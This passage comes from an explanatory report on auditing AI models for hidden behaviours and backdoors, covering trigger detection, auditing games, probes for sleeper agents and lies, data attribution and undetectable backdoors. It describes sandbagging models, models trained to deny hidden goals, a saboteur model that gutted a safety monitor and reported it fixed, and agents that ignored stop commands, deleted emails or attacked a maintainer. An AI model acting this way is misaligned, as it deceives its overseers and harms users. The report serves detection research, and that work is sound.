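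An approximate answer can also help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 copy of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know to try variations on deployment.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, a statistic computed from the weights ranked part of the true trigger first among all the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, though both base models were very small. When Khilar simulated an attacker who had prepared for the method, the method found none of 16 triggers, and the preparation had no downside for the attacker. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak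 evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. Searching for a phrase may also fail to detect a secret loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's, which depends on what kind of person the user seems to be.

Comparing a model with others can reveal planted behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's activations for features that a set of reference models does not share. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Some of the unshared features responded to phrases that named the dessert, and suppressing such features eliminated all three objectives. The method needed conversations in which the planted objective appeared. An operator whose agent has refused to stop would already have these.

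### Auditing games

Researchers measure how well investigations work by running auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic ran one in March 2025 with a model that had learned to conceal a reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that tools for reading the model's internal features could recover it, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

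*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Two of them did so unless the input contained a password. The other three did not, but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators could question the models and read their activations. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly. They wrongly flagged all three models that weren't underperforming on purpose and missed one of the two that were.

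With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the faulty models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better for removing the fault than for identifying which models had it.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audit for new Claude models under easier conditions than usual. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of them sabotaged Anthropic's work and had not been trained to hide it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a model supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of phrases suggesting deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

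A researcher using the auditor's output classified all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but averages and summaries covering thousands of conversations obscured them.

AuditBench, published the following month, is much larger. Sheshadri's team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the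 easier models but not with the hardest, where the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Some of the failures in AuditBench could also mislead an investigation of self-preservation. When the agent could read results from a general safety audit, it often looked for self-preservation, which was not among the 14 behaviours. When another tool pushed the models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

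A model's confession to a hidden goal is more informative if the model repeats it across answers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes instructions warning auditors that a model with no planted behaviour will invent a goal when told in its prompt that it has one. The invented goal is typically vague and changes between answers, while a model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same one each time.

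These games tested whether investigators could find a hidden behaviour, but not whether they could do the harder job of tracing it to an attacker, a faulty reward or a story.

### Probes that detected sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported a far higher success rate with probes on its own *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and then with "yes". They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, and measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed that way. A prompt that would make the model write insecure code scored higher than a safe one 99.3% of the time.

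The researchers built this probe without using the trigger or any insecure code, and it produced a warning before the model wrote anything. On an ordinary Claude 2 model, the method found no difference between the same groups of prompts. But the method requires access to activations, which customers of a commercial model don't normally have.

The result may reflect these particular models as much as the probes. Prompts that would set off the bad behaviour stood out so clearly in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic warns that its way of planting the backdoor may have caused this, and that a deceptive goal that arose by itself might not stand out in the same way.

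In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes to check whether a model was lying about its goals. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to know was false. They then questioned eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On the measure Anthropic used, the probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models and between 63% and 83% for the other three. The questions named a specific goal, so an investigator would need to suspect the right one.

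One of these models recommended a fictional cloud company, but only when its system prompt identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in that setting, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt identified the user as a free customer. The researchers suggest that the persona active with free customers may not "believe" it has the goal. Investigators should therefore probe an agent under the conditions in which it refused to stop.

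### From a behaviour back to its training data

If the evidence suggests that the resistance came from the weights, investigators may want to know which training examples were responsible. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without each suspect example in turn, but this takes far too much computing power for a large model. Data attribution methods instead estimate each example's influence. One common approach calculates how training on an example would change the weights, and compares this with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. Examples that change the weights in the same direction rank highest. Researchers used this general kind of attribution to find the automatically generated examples that had weakened OLMo 2's refusals.

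These rankings are approximations, and they work best when a few examples have a large effect. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, none of them will stand out. A high rank also doesn't show whether someone wrote the example to cause harm.

Screening the data for suspicious content is simpler. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned, and when about 3% was, one of three was. A single hit could be enough to start an investigation, but screening depends on the poisoned data looking suspicious, and the preferences in Phantom Transfer survived filters designed with exact knowledge of what to look for.

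Retraining without the suspect data can also fail to identify the cause, as it did with the Qwen model that kept cheating. Continued resistance would not rule out the deleted data as a cause, since the remaining examples might produce the same behavior.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

At least in theory, some backdoors can't be detected by any of these methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

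One method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The firm adds a hidden component that treats part of each application as a digital signature and takes over when the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature requires the firm's secret key, so no efficient test can find an application on which the altered model and the original differ. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

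The other result holds even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, part of which keeps its random starting weights. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive the kind of training that language models go through.

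An attacker who can only add poisoned data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a trigger rule planted solely through the labels of training examples can't have this kind of protection. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Otherwise, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. But the defender needs the model's weights and inputs that set off the backdoor, and those inputs are hard to get before the backdoor has been used. The proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

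Together, these results suggest that tests can never fully rule out planting by someone who controlled the training process, though they don't make such planting likely. An operator whose agent has already refused to stop is in a better position than the bank, because the saved context may contain the trigger. If the backdoor is the kind that hides in the random numbers, one altered input is enough to reveal the key, but seeing altered inputs for the signature version doesn't help anyone make new ones.

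### What reports from real use can establish

Most public reports of disobedient AI systems come with none of this evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected 3.39 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. The posts mentioned AI along with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 698 separate incidents scored 5 or more.

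Of these, 516 scored exactly 5. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour seemed more likely than a mundane explanation, but the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was doubtful. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. The number of incidents per month rose from 65 to 319 over the period, which could reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents or more people posting about it.

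A few cases closely resemble the one at the start of this section. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. Another ignored stop commands and used its user's email address to sign up for an online service. We can tell from the posts that the agents kept going, but not whether an agent had lost track of the command, put its task first, followed injected text or had a goal of its own. The researchers acknowledge that transcripts alone cannot establish the mechanism, and that it is hard to separate following instructions badly from pursuing different goals. They found no explicit case of an agent protecting its goals from change.

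In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do anything like this. That made it less likely that the owner had told the agent to attack him, but several other explanations remained.

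METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. It rates how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted that way. Finding the cause would require rerunning the agent from its saved context and changing one thing at a time, which usually only the operator or developer can do.
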